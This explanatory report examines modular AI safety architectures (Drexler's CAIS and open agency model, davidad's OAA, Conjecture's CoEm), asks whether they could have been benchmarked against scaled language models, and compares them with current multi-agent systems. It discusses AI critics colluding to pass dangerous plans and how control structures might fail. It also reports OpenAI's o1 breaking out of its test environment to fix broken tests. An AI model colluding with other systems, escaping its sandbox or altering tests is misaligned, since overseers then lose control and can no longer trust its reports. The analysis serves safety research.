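# AI safety architectures proposed without working prototypes: Comprehensive AI Services, open agency and cognitive emulation

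## What were the proposals, and what counts as a demonstration?

Between 2019 and 2023, several AI safety researchers proposed building advanced AI from separate, limited parts. They hoped that if planning, checking and acting were in different components, and people could inspect what passed between them, a fault in one component need not become a catastrophe. Meanwhile, the leading companies were training single neural networks on more and more text, which led to systems such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. None of the proposals came with a working system that anyone could measure against a large language model.

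Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is the oldest of the three proposals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as something that many task-focused services, including services that develop new services, could provide together with no single agent at the centre.

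David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). Under this plan, AI systems would help people write a formal model of the world. A checking program would then have to establish limits on an AI's behaviour, relative to that model, before anyone deployed it.

Drexler returned to the subject in February 2023 with the open agency model, which is separate from davidad's open agency architecture despite the similar name. *The Open Agency Model* describes a system in which generative models propose plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and task-focused agents carry them out.

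Conjecture, a London AI safety company, announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) in a blog post the same month. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building AI from understood parts that reason as people do and stay within roughly human abilities.

| Date | Safety proposal | Language model | What its authors released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | CAIS | | A book-length report |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2 | A paper with test scores, then the model in stages |
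| May 2020 | | GPT-3 | A paper with test scores, then paid access |
| January 2022 | | InstructGPT | GPT-3 models with further training on human feedback |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT | A free public service |
| December 2022 | OAA | | A blog post, marked as an early draft |
| February 2023 | Open agency model | | A blog post |
| February 2023 | CoEm | | A blog post without technical details |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 | A report with test scores, and paid access |

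CAIS came out a month before GPT-2, so Drexler could not have compared his services with the models that later dominated the field. The later proposals could not avoid that comparison, and it was getting harder to do well in it. davidad posted his draft twenty days after the release of ChatGPT. Conjecture announced CoEm in February 2023, seventeen days before GPT-4. A team that started on a prototype that month would have had to compare it with a stronger model before writing much code.

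### How developers make a scaled language model

A scaled language model is a large neural network trained on text (and often images) whose abilities grow mainly with compute, data and size. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert assessment, they filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and try to improve the balance of topics and sources.

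Pretraining comes next, and it takes most of the data and a great deal of computing power. The text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could follow. If the token that really follows is x_t, the penalty is

−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

which is close to zero when the network gave that token a probability near 1 and large when it gave it a probability near 0. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the weights. Such abilities emerge because they help with prediction.

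The average penalty falls fairly smoothly as developers add data, computing power and weights. That regularity gave OpenAI a reason to go from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. It was much less useful for predicting which abilities a bigger model would have, and this was one of Conjecture's main complaints.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers use post-training to teach it to do so, training the same network further on example answers and using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and more training shifts the language model towards outputs the reward model predicts people will prefer. Post-training was once mostly a way to make a model usable. heise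 online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the expert assessment, reported that by 2026 developers were increasingly relying on it for new abilities as well.

### Network, training method and organisation

A safety proposal can change the network itself, how developers train it, or how they organise components into a system. A rough way to tell these apart is to ask what happens to the weights.

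Changing the network's design changes the computation itself, for instance by making its internal steps readable to people. The old weights would not work in the new network. A new training method keeps the design but produces different weights. RLHF is an example, since the InstructGPT models shared their basic design with GPT-3 but OpenAI trained them further. A change of organisation can leave every weight as it was. It determines how many components there are, what information each one receives, which actions each may take, and whose approval a plan needs before it is carried out.

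The proposals mostly concern organisation. Drexler stated that his model covers "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that a large and highly capable model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. In CAIS he had already followed a practice from software engineering, specifying a service by what it does and leaving its implementation open. His March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, applies the same approach to language models, which would work on bounded tasks with designated inputs and a designated range of actions.

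OAA and CoEm fit the category less neatly. davidad's plan organises a system by separating modelling the world, planning and acting, but it also requires training to produce a world-model that people can understand and policies (learned rules for choosing actions) that a program can verify. Conjecture proposed composing simpler systems, each running on either a neural network or ordinary code, so long as it did nothing unaccounted for in the background. Conjecture's undated web page *Cognitive Emulation* also lists training language models "for specific, predictable tasks", so its proposal involves training too.

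A training method is easier to test than an organisation. A developer can train one network in the old way and the new way, then put the same questions to both versions. To test an organisation, someone must first build all of it and then find tasks large enough for its structure to matter. Drexler accepted that a single agent may be both efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks, and wrote that his model fits best when the work resembles building a factory or developing a drug. The usual tests for language models in early 2023 were exam questions and short programming problems, which are close to the worst case for his model.

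### Prototypes, baselines and the alignment tax

In this report, a prototype is a working system that contains the feature on which a proposal's safety claim depends. davidad cited MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an existing example of the separation he wanted between learning a world-model and planning with it. But his safety claim rests on people understanding the world-model, and he acknowledged that MuZero's developers did not train theirs for any form of interpretability. MuZero is decent evidence that this separation can produce strong play, but it is not a prototype of OAA.

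A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare results. A baseline is the existing system that teams measure a new one against. For most of these proposals, the relevant baseline is the best scaled language model available at the time, so it changes as better models appear.

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by using a safer method instead of the strongest available one. If the strongest system solves 80% of a benchmark and a safer one solves 72% for the same money, the tax is 8 percentage points of performance. If the safer system instead reaches 80% but costs three times as much to run, the tax is two extra dollars for every dollar spent running the strongest system.

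Drexler, davidad and Conjecture had very different expectations of how much developers would lose by adopting their architectures, and nobody had measured the loss. Drexler thought it might be close to nothing for his. He argued that developers could follow the services pattern without losing speed or efficiency, and that they adopt safety strategies more readily when these fit the momentum of AI development. davidad hoped that formal checking would become practical soon enough for a sufficiently large coalition to benefit overall from switching. Conjecture expected CoEm to be a slower path to artificial general intelligence, and compared the gap to that between the chess programs Deep Blue, which took a lot of bespoke human work, and AlphaZero, which is simpler in some respects and far stronger.

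### Three tests of a comparable demonstration

The builders of a proposed architecture can compare it with a scaled language model only if they run a prototype on the same tasks as the model, state the prototype's cost, and measure the safety property itself.

The same tasks and scoring are required because builders who choose their own tasks tend to choose ones that suit their system.

A demonstration needs to report the resources it used, because a system of several models can become more accurate simply by running them more often. A commenter under Drexler's post guessed that querying clusters of models in the way he proposed would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware at the time of use. With 20 times the computing budget, a single model can attempt each task 20 times and keep the best answer, so a fair comparison gives the baseline the same budget as the new system. The comparison should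 also count human labour, since several of these designs rely on people to review plans.

How to measure an architecture's safety depends on what its author claimed. For the open agency model, a test should measure how often harmful plans get past the critics, including when the proposer and the critics are copies of the same model. For OAA, it should check whether limits that a checker has established against the world-model also hold in the world. For CoEm, it should check whether engineers can predict before a run what the system will be unable to do. In each case, the builders also need the same measurement for the baseline for comparison.

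An invented example shows how an experiment can look sound and still fall short. A team tests a language model on a benchmark of 100 software faults, and this baseline repairs 70 of them at a cost of $1 per fault. The team then builds a system in which one instance of the model proposes a repair, another criticises it and another applies it. This system repairs 76 faults at $3 per fault. For a fair comparison, the team also gives the baseline $3 per fault, letting it try each one three times, and it repairs 73. The new system therefore has a small lead on the same tasks at the same cost per fault.

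On safety, the team claims that the critic stops repairs that open a security hole, and it reports zero harmful repairs in 100 runs. But neither system proposed such a repair in those runs, so the result is no evidence for the claim. A critic that approved everything would have scored the same. The team should have planted, say, 50 repairs with a hidden security hole among the proposals, and counted how many the critic stopped and how many the single model stopped when told to review its own work. It should also have counted the good repairs that the critic rejected, since a critic that rejects everything would stop every planted repair.

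### The hypothesis, and two senses of "stalled"

This report examines the hypothesis that the proposals stalled because nobody could compare them with scaled models. A company deciding what to build next has limited researchers and computing power, and it had measured gains as evidence for scaling but only arguments for the alternatives. RLHF also began as a safety idea, but its developers could show people a model's outputs with and without it.

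Some readers asked for evidence of this kind at the time. One commenter under Drexler's post wanted a much deeper technical comparison between open agencies and unitary agents. A commenter under davidad's post argued that if the central mathematical step worked at all, a minimal toy example of it should exist, and reported that davidad seemed to agree and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. These comments show that some readers noticed the gap, but it is much harder to establish whether it influenced anyone with a budget.

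Other explanations were available from the start. Conjecture's evidence was missing partly because the company deliberately withheld technical details, believing that most other developers were racing towards systems as powerful and general as possible. In the LessWrong discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader argued that a small organisation has influence through components that others can add to their own systems, and that CoEm was disconnected from everyone else's work and would matter only if Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily well. Another reader considered the distance from other approaches an advantage. If the first reader was right, even an excellent demonstration might have changed little, because a company such as OpenAI could not have adopted part of CoEm without adopting the whole programme.

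Besides a stalled proposal with no demonstration, the hypothesis therefore requires someone who could have built the demonstration and someone else who would have been willing to act on the result.

"Stalled" is also ambiguous. A proposal can describe where AI is going, in which case it stalls if the field goes somewhere else. This can be checked without a prototype by looking at what companies build. A proposal can also be a programme to build something, in which case it stalls if the people behind it stop or never begin. CAIS was both, because Drexler said that his model describes how AI development already works and also prescribes that developers deliberately keep to the pattern. The description could therefore come true without anyone carrying out the programme, for example if companies assembled products from many components for purely commercial reasons. The open agency model is similar,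 since Drexler remarked that people often use AI this way already and argued that the pattern scales.

The hypothesis about missing demonstrations applies mainly to programmes, because a forecast can succeed or fail whether or not its author builds anything. CoEm was only a programme, since Conjecture's whole case assumed that the rest of the field was heading in another direction. OAA was also a programme, but "stalled" doesn't describe its later history well. In a March 2024 note, davidad described the original draft as largely outdated. His own thesis for Safeguarded AI, a research programme with British public funding, had superseded it.

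## What did Drexler propose, and could it have been tested?

In the mid-2010s, most writing about dangerous AI concerned a single system with goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the usual scenario, a system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next, until it is far more capable than anyone who might want to stop it. Drexler wrote CAIS as an alternative. He circulated it as Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. It still reads more like forty linked memos than a design for a system.

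### A service that makes other services

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's proposal in January 2019 that is easier to follow than the original. Shah defined a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system's task ends once it has translated the sentence it was given. An excellent translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would not need to plan for next week.

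A collection of such services would have gaps, so Drexler included the service of developing new ones. Suppose a hospital wants help reading a rare type of scan and no existing system can do it. One service asks the doctors what they need. Others propose a design, train a network, try to make it fail, and monitor its performance after release. None of these services could read the scans at the start, and none has to modify itself to produce a system that can. For Drexler, general intelligence is this open-ended ability to develop missing capabilities. The "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

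The same reasoning applies to AI research. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Drexler pointed to programs that in 2017 were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what those programs searched through. More automation would speed up research, perhaps explosively, without any one system rewriting itself. This process could produce a self-modifying agent, but Drexler thought it would not need one.

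He also thought people could supervise fast research without slowing it down, by setting objectives or monitoring results while the work continued rather than taking part in each step. He meant this to apply to basic research, such as work on training methods, but expected much more human involvement for products that act on the world.

Drexler also argued that learning and acting can be separate, even though people do both with the same brain, often at the same time. He imagined an expert who can no longer form long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system, stopping, and releasing a fixed version. They can test that version for as long as they like without changing it. A system that keeps learning while in use may no longer be the one they tested.

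Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replied that this holds for goals about the indefinite future. He argued that gathering resources is wasted effort for a system that only has to translate a sentence, and that training for speed and accuracy would tend to remove this behavior. Shah doubted that this answered the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while running. A network with access to outside memory might do that even after its developers had stopped training it.

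A bounded task can also reward a system for taking control of something, if doing so helps it finish in time. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Donald Hobson objected that breaking out of a restricted environment is easy. Shah replied that under CAIS a system becomes competent through practice, so a first attempt to break out would fail and training would discourage another. That was a reasonable reply in 2019. But OpenAI's o1 model later broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, which helped it with a bounded task, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

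### Description, forecast and advice

Part of CAIS describes the AI of 2019, when increasingly automated research was producing systems that translated text, steered cars or recognised faces. Drexler also forecast that services would expand to cover practically any task, and would become very capable before anyone built a general agent. He thought such an agent would by then offer little that people couldn't already get.

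Drexler advised developers to separate the systems that develop AI from the products, have components compete with and criticise one another, and test components before reusing them. Shah read CAIS as mostly descriptive. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, found it most valuable as a research agenda and less useful as a guide to the period that worried him most.

Drexler expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He accepted that advanced AI services would make AGI easier to build, but he hoped they would also help people contain it.

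Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, doubted that they would have time, because as soon as a planning service and a service that carries out plans both existed, someone could connect them to each other and to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't count this as an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole combination towards one long-term goal and people could still inspect the plan. But he agreed that Drexler's arguments that general agents would arrive later were not strong enough to convince everyone. Something like Wei Dai's scenario happened in 2023, when programmers built AutoGPT, which calls a language model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out.

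### Would separate services be competitive?

Shah's main objection was that deep learning developers had recently got better results in computer vision and language processing by training one network from input to output than by designing the intermediate steps themselves. He expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected general agents to overtake them later at most tasks.

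Drexler answered by email that integrated agents seem simpler only because of an "illusion of simplicity". An agent that designs aircraft still has to interpret a request, turn it into specifications, generate candidate designs and test them. Putting these steps inside an opaque system hides them but doesn't remove them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a general agent is simple, but a weaker answer to Shah, because developers don't need to know how to design the steps if training can produce them.

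One commenter suggested a compromise in which services pass training signals to each other. For instance, a translation service could send its errors back to a language model that it shares with other services. Shah broadly agreed, but he expected the information passing between services to become harder for people to read. That would be a serious loss because Drexler accepted that each service might be opaque and relied on clear channels between them to keep the whole system open to inspection.

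In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo argued that Drexler's proposal faces a trade-off, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that competes with a unified agent. He gave writing the post as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how to divide the work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People also reuse most of their mental abilities across tasks, so if many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to put them in one system.

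Ngo also worried that an overseer coordinating the services on a long and complicated project would be hard to keep bounded, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and a great deal of time. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well, but this raises the same disagreement about whether the divided version can compete.

Commercial pressure could make this worse. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and somebody may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his own text, Drexler was more hopeful, arguing that leaders usually have time to consider strategic decisions and so can take excellent suggestions from an AI without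 handing over control. This works only if the leaders can tell which suggestions are excellent.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern also expected agents to outcompete tools. Tool AIs only compute answers and leave people to decide what to do with them, while agent AIs act for themselves and learn how to learn. Gwern expected tools to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable because he regarded every problem as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system learns from the results of its actions.

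Part of this argument doesn't apply to CAIS, since Drexler's services include systems that steer cars, and he expected stable, task-focused agents among them. Gwern's point about learning is harder to answer. If agents that learn as they act turn out much better than fixed ones, developers will be reluctant to give up that advantage to make testing easier. Language models provide some evidence for each side. They got most of their early knowledge from a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything, which supports Drexler's view. But developers have since worked to make them more agentic because, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?* puts it, "Their users want it."

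### The open agency model, with a bridge as an example

By February 2023, language models could do many of the tasks Drexler had assigned to separate services, and his new proposal used them. He contrasted an "open agency" with a unitary agent, a single system that holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out. He had in mind long projects such as planning a bridge, and an invented example shows who does what.

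A town council sets the goal. It wants a two-lane bridge across the river within three years, for at most £40 million, with the river open to boats throughout. The council gives the system these requirements as a prompt, perhaps with a rough sketch or the plans of an earlier bridge. If the council changes its mind, it writes a new prompt. Drexler saw this as an advantage over a unitary agent, which might defend its existing goal against change.

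Several generative models then produce, say, 20 plans, most of which the council will never use. Drexler had described in 2019 how an AI design service might do this. One component talks to the client, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. A loop then generates, simulates and scores designs, and a library stores useful pieces for later projects.

Separate critics check each plan's load calculations, flood risk and budget, while a model of human approval estimates what residents will object to. The critics can reject a plan just because it is poorly explained. The council then uses the critics' comparisons to choose from the remaining plans. Drexler did not specify how much of this choice people should make themselves, and readers who commented on his post interpreted him differently. One thought that people would rule on every decision and worried about the delay,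 while another assumed that an AI model would apply people's preferences automatically.

Systems other than the planning model carry out the chosen plan. One orders steel, another schedules the crews and a third controls machinery, each with a limited job and budget. Independent monitors compare the work with the plan. If they find soft ground under a pier, construction there stops and the planners receive a new prompt that includes the finding.

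Drexler suggested that developers could use RLHF to fit each model to its role, and that the other roles would limit the damage if this training went slightly wrong. For example, a planner with a hidden preference for a bad design would have to get the design past critics, a council, and construction agents that can spend only small amounts at a time.

His readers were less sure that the structure produced these benefits. One pointed out that developers can also give a unitary agent a budget and make it write down its plans. The same reader also argued that a system of well-behaved parts can behave badly as a whole, just as a corporation can do harm that nobody in it intends, and that the goals of such organisations are notoriously hard to change. This criticism is fair, because Drexler compares a carefully managed agency with an agent that is hardly managed at all.

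Another reader questioned how much control people gain by choosing among plans. Choosing one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits about what the chooser wants, which is about 4.3 bits for 20 plans and about 32 bits, or four bytes, for four billion. A detailed plan contains thousands of bytes. He suggested repeated feedback on pairs of plans, because each comparison can add another bit. The arithmetic is right, although the council also expresses its wishes in the prompt and in later revisions. The planner would still supply most of the detail, so the council would depend heavily on its critics to notice flaws in the plan.

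### Could the critics collude?

Drexler relied on AI critics rather than the formal checking davidad relied on. Critics help only if they report the faults they find, and some safety researchers expected highly capable systems to cover for one another. Drexler had argued against this expectation in 2019, using a list of conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
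| --- | --- |
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and some have opposing objectives |
| They meet repeatedly and can see what the others did | Each makes a single decision, mostly unseen by the others |
| All of them know these circumstances | Each lacks much of the relevant information |

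Memory matters because a lasting deal needs a way to return favours and punish betrayal. In the bridge example, the developers would load a fresh, fixed copy of each critic for each job. That copy would have the drawings and the safety code but no record of earlier bridges, and nobody would need to tell it which model produced the design. To pass off a dangerous design as safe, a planner would have to get every critic to cooperate without any past dealings to build on. Drexler thought developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because varied proposals and critics give better answers.

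Drexler also considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves must exist and coordinate without exchanging messages. He argued that such systems would also infer that there were critics unlike themselves, with opposing jobs, and would conclude that deception was too risky. A commenter noted in 2023 that this makes collusion avoidable but not impossible. The argument also requires the critics to differ in ways that affect their judgement.

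Even critics that never collude can make the same mistake. Suppose each of five critics misses a particular fault with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 cases. Now suppose that half of those misses come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because they learned from the same text. With probability c = 0.1 they all miss the fault together. Otherwise each misses it with probability r = (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11, and the probability that all five miss it is

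c + (1 − c)r⁵ ≈ 0.1.

The fault now gets past the critics in about one case in ten. Adding more critics of the same kind would hardly help, and wiping their memories wouldn't either. The only remedy is to find critics that tend to miss different faults, which was difficult in early 2023 because the few strong language models had been trained on much of the same internet text.

Letting any critic veto a plan also means that more good plans are rejected. If each of the five critics independently rejects 5% of good plans, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

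### Experiments that were within reach

Nobody could benchmark the 2019 report as a whole, but several of its claims were testable separately, at least on a small scale.

| Claim | Possible test in 2019 | Possible test in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate services can match one general system | Train one network on 20 tasks and 20 networks on one task each, with the same total resources | Compare one language model with a set of specialised models at the same running cost |
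| Research can speed up without a self-modifying agent | Measure the time that automated design search saves researchers | Measure how much a language model speeds up work on its successor |
| Training on bounded tasks gives bounded behaviour | Offer a game-playing agent resources that are useful only after the game ends | Give a language model access and money that its task doesn't require |
| Separate roles catch more bad plans | Build a planner and a critic for a small simulated task | Plant bad plans in an open agency and in a single agent that reviews its own work |
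| Diverse critics without memory don't collude | Have simple agents play a game that rewards collusion, and vary their number, similarity and memory | Reward language models for approving each other's bad plans, and vary the same conditions |

Drexler's own report includes a result relevant to the first claim. Google had trained one translation network on 12 language pairs, with no more weights than it had used for a single pair, and the shared network performed reasonably close to the best single-pair ones. Later, larger multilingual networks did better than the earlier single-pair ones. Drexler cited the result to show that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, but it also supports Ngo's suspicion that services with similar needs will end up in one system.

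Languages have a lot in common, so this is weak evidence about whether translation and driving belong together. For tasks that are further apart, a commenter on Shah's summary proposed connecting the inner layers of two networks, for example one that plays Mario and one that translates Greek, to see whether training made much use of the connections. The experiment would have needed few resources, but the commenter only suggested it. OpenAI came closer to the first test in 2020, when it compared GPT-3 with specialised systems on dozens of language tasks. GPT-3, which had no further training for individual tasks, beat some of these systems and lost to others.

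The second claim had partial support from the start. When a program finds a better network design, it automates that part of research without any agent modifying itself. Drexler inferred that the rest of research could be automated in the same way, but no experiment in 2019 could have settled that. Nor could anyone compare his route with a self-modifying agent, because no such agent existed.

The test of bounded behaviour needs to compare an agent trained on single games with a control trained on long series of games. The control should collect resources that become useful only in the next game, and the first agent should ignore them. If both collected them, Drexler's inference from bounded training to bounded behaviour would be doubtful. The o1 case doesn't settle this, because o1 broke out to complete its current task, and Drexler's argument gives the least assurance about such actions.

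The year of the test matters most for the claims about roles and critics. In 2019 no language model could write a sensible plan for a bridge, let alone criticise one, so a test would have needed toy agents in a toy world. It could have shown which of Drexler's five conditions mattered most for simple systems, but it would have shown very little about superintelligent ones.

By the spring of 2023, almost anyone could have afforded a useful test of the critics. Five critics could have reviewed each of 200 plans with a planted fault under four conditions, such as copies of one model or different models, with and without shared memory. If each critic read 3,000 tokens and wrote 500 per review, the 4,000 reviews would have cost about $480 at GPT-4's launch prices (3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written). The researchers' time would have cost far more. The test would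 have shown whether separate critics catch planted faults, but not how an open agency would perform on a project that lasts for years.

Drexler published no such experiment with his post. Other groups have since tested multi-agent systems in which models plan for or criticise one another, though mostly for purposes other than evaluating his proposal.

### Drexler's review of his predictions

In July 2023 Drexler compared much of his 2019 report with what had happened since. He concluded that its abstract model fitted well, even though language models had developed very differently from anything he had foreseen. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He took this to show that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt the same model to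 many roles with prompts and further training.

He thought other parts had held up better. Language models had learned a great deal without acting in the world, which strengthened his case for separating learning from acting. They could also predict what people would approve of, as he had hoped, and developers were using AI feedback to help train other systems. He added that developers could make collusion less likely by using training and prompting to make models more diverse, and by leaving out persistent memory. He did not report measuring how much the resulting judgements differed.

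Drexler came to think that developers could, and probably would, build general agents more directly than he had supposed, though he still saw little value in them compared with services. He was also concerned that a language model, which may have no goals of its own, can play a character that does, including one with plans for world conquest.

Drexler's argument from complexity held up least well. In 2019 he argued that fitting every ability into a single agent would make AI harder to build. Language models later showed how a single system could have a very broad range of abilities. Drexler accepted that this weakened his argument considerably, but he did not think it was decisive.

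The good overall fit is weaker evidence for Drexler's model than it seems, because he left open how anyone would build a service. His model fits 20 small networks and one enormous network equally well, although Shah and Ngo had disagreed with him about which would be more competitive. When one general model took over many of the jobs, Drexler could still count each job as a service. He could not reinterpret the complexity argument in this way, because it was about how hard the systems would be to build, and developers found that out by building them.

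## Are today's multi-agent systems the prototype Drexler lacked?

Drexler's open agency model needed language models that could plan, criticise and act in separate roles. Companies now build systems that divide work roughly this way, though mostly for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one, a research feature for the company's Claude language models.

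Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an example Anthropic gives. A lead agent works out a strategy and saves it outside its context (the text it can read at one time), because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents with their own contexts and gives each an objective, an output format, suggested tools and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent merges these and creates more subagents if it finds gaps. Finally, a citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

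Anthropic later built a system for writing whole applications that includes something closer to the critics Drexler proposed. A planner expands a short request into a specification, and a generator writes the program. An evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and sends back any stage that falls below a set standard. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on the criteria for finishing it, and one stage had 27 of them.

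### Comparison with the open agency model

| Open agency model | Research system | Application builder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several models propose different plans | One lead agent makes the plan | One planner writes the specification |
| Independent critics compare the plans | No separate critic of the plan | One evaluator, also a Claude model, reviews each stage |
| People choose a plan | The user asks a question and gets a report | The user writes one to four sentences and gets a program |
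| Agents with limited tasks and budgets carry it out | Subagents have limited tasks and suggested numbers of tool calls | One generator builds everything |
| Critics keep no memory of earlier jobs | Subagents have separate contexts | Generator and evaluator exchange files throughout |

The research system's subagents match the bounded roles in *Role Architectures* well. Their budgets are looser than Drexler's, because Anthropic set them as guidelines in the agents' instructions. Anthropic added these guidelines after early versions created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question.

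Neither system gives people a choice among plans. This would be easy to add by having the lead agent write five plans and asking the user to pick one, but few people would want the delay for a web search. Having a choice matters more when a system spends money or controls machinery.

The application builder does have a critic, but it is a single evaluator that negotiates repeatedly with the agent it is judging. Drexler listed repeated contact among the conditions that make collusion easier. Anthropic wanted the evaluator to find bugs, so it had no reason to worry about collusion. Neither system is a prototype of the open agency model, because both lack the independent critics and human choice that the model's safety claim depends on. They do show that developers will separate roles when it helps them finish a job.

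### Do several agents do better than one?

In Anthropic's own research tests, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is presumably a relative gain, which would take a score of 40% to about 76%. But Anthropic also reported that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4 alone.

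Anthropic thought that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic considered them a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and thought most coding tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did.

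Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of organisation from the effect of spending. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the reasoning tokens. Besides a single agent, they tested four arrangements:

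- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs together.
- Centralised agents take instructions from a lead agent, which also checks their work.
- Decentralised agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid systems have a lead agent and some direct discussion between the others.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent score | Worst multi-agent result, relative to single agent |
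| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% |

The average effect was a loss of 0.3%, but results ranged from a loss of 70% to a gain of 80.8%. Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. The centralised system assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the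 inventory.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a benchmark. This is a rule of thumb, because the statistical support for it weakened when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Their token figures are somewhat confusing, because they say that all the systems had the same reasoning budget but also that multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. They found that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised system.

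Messages between agents add to token use. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. The lead agent's context also limits how many reports it can merge at once. A lead agent with room for 200,000 tokens can read at most 20 reports of 10,000 tokens each. For web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

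Studies often compare a multi-agent system with a single answer from one model, which favors the multi-agent system. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 cases where the multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also had a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline. On average, multi-agent systems did 4.2 percentage points worse than baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget.

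In Choi and colleagues' study, one of the nine, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. But a simple majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so collecting five answers improved accuracy and debating them then lost some of that gain.

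Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of how debate can do this. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents start out right, the expected change in that fraction is

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative when p > a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, debate makes the agents worse if more than 75% of them were already right. Stronger models will more often start above the threshold, unless they also become better at resisting bad arguments.

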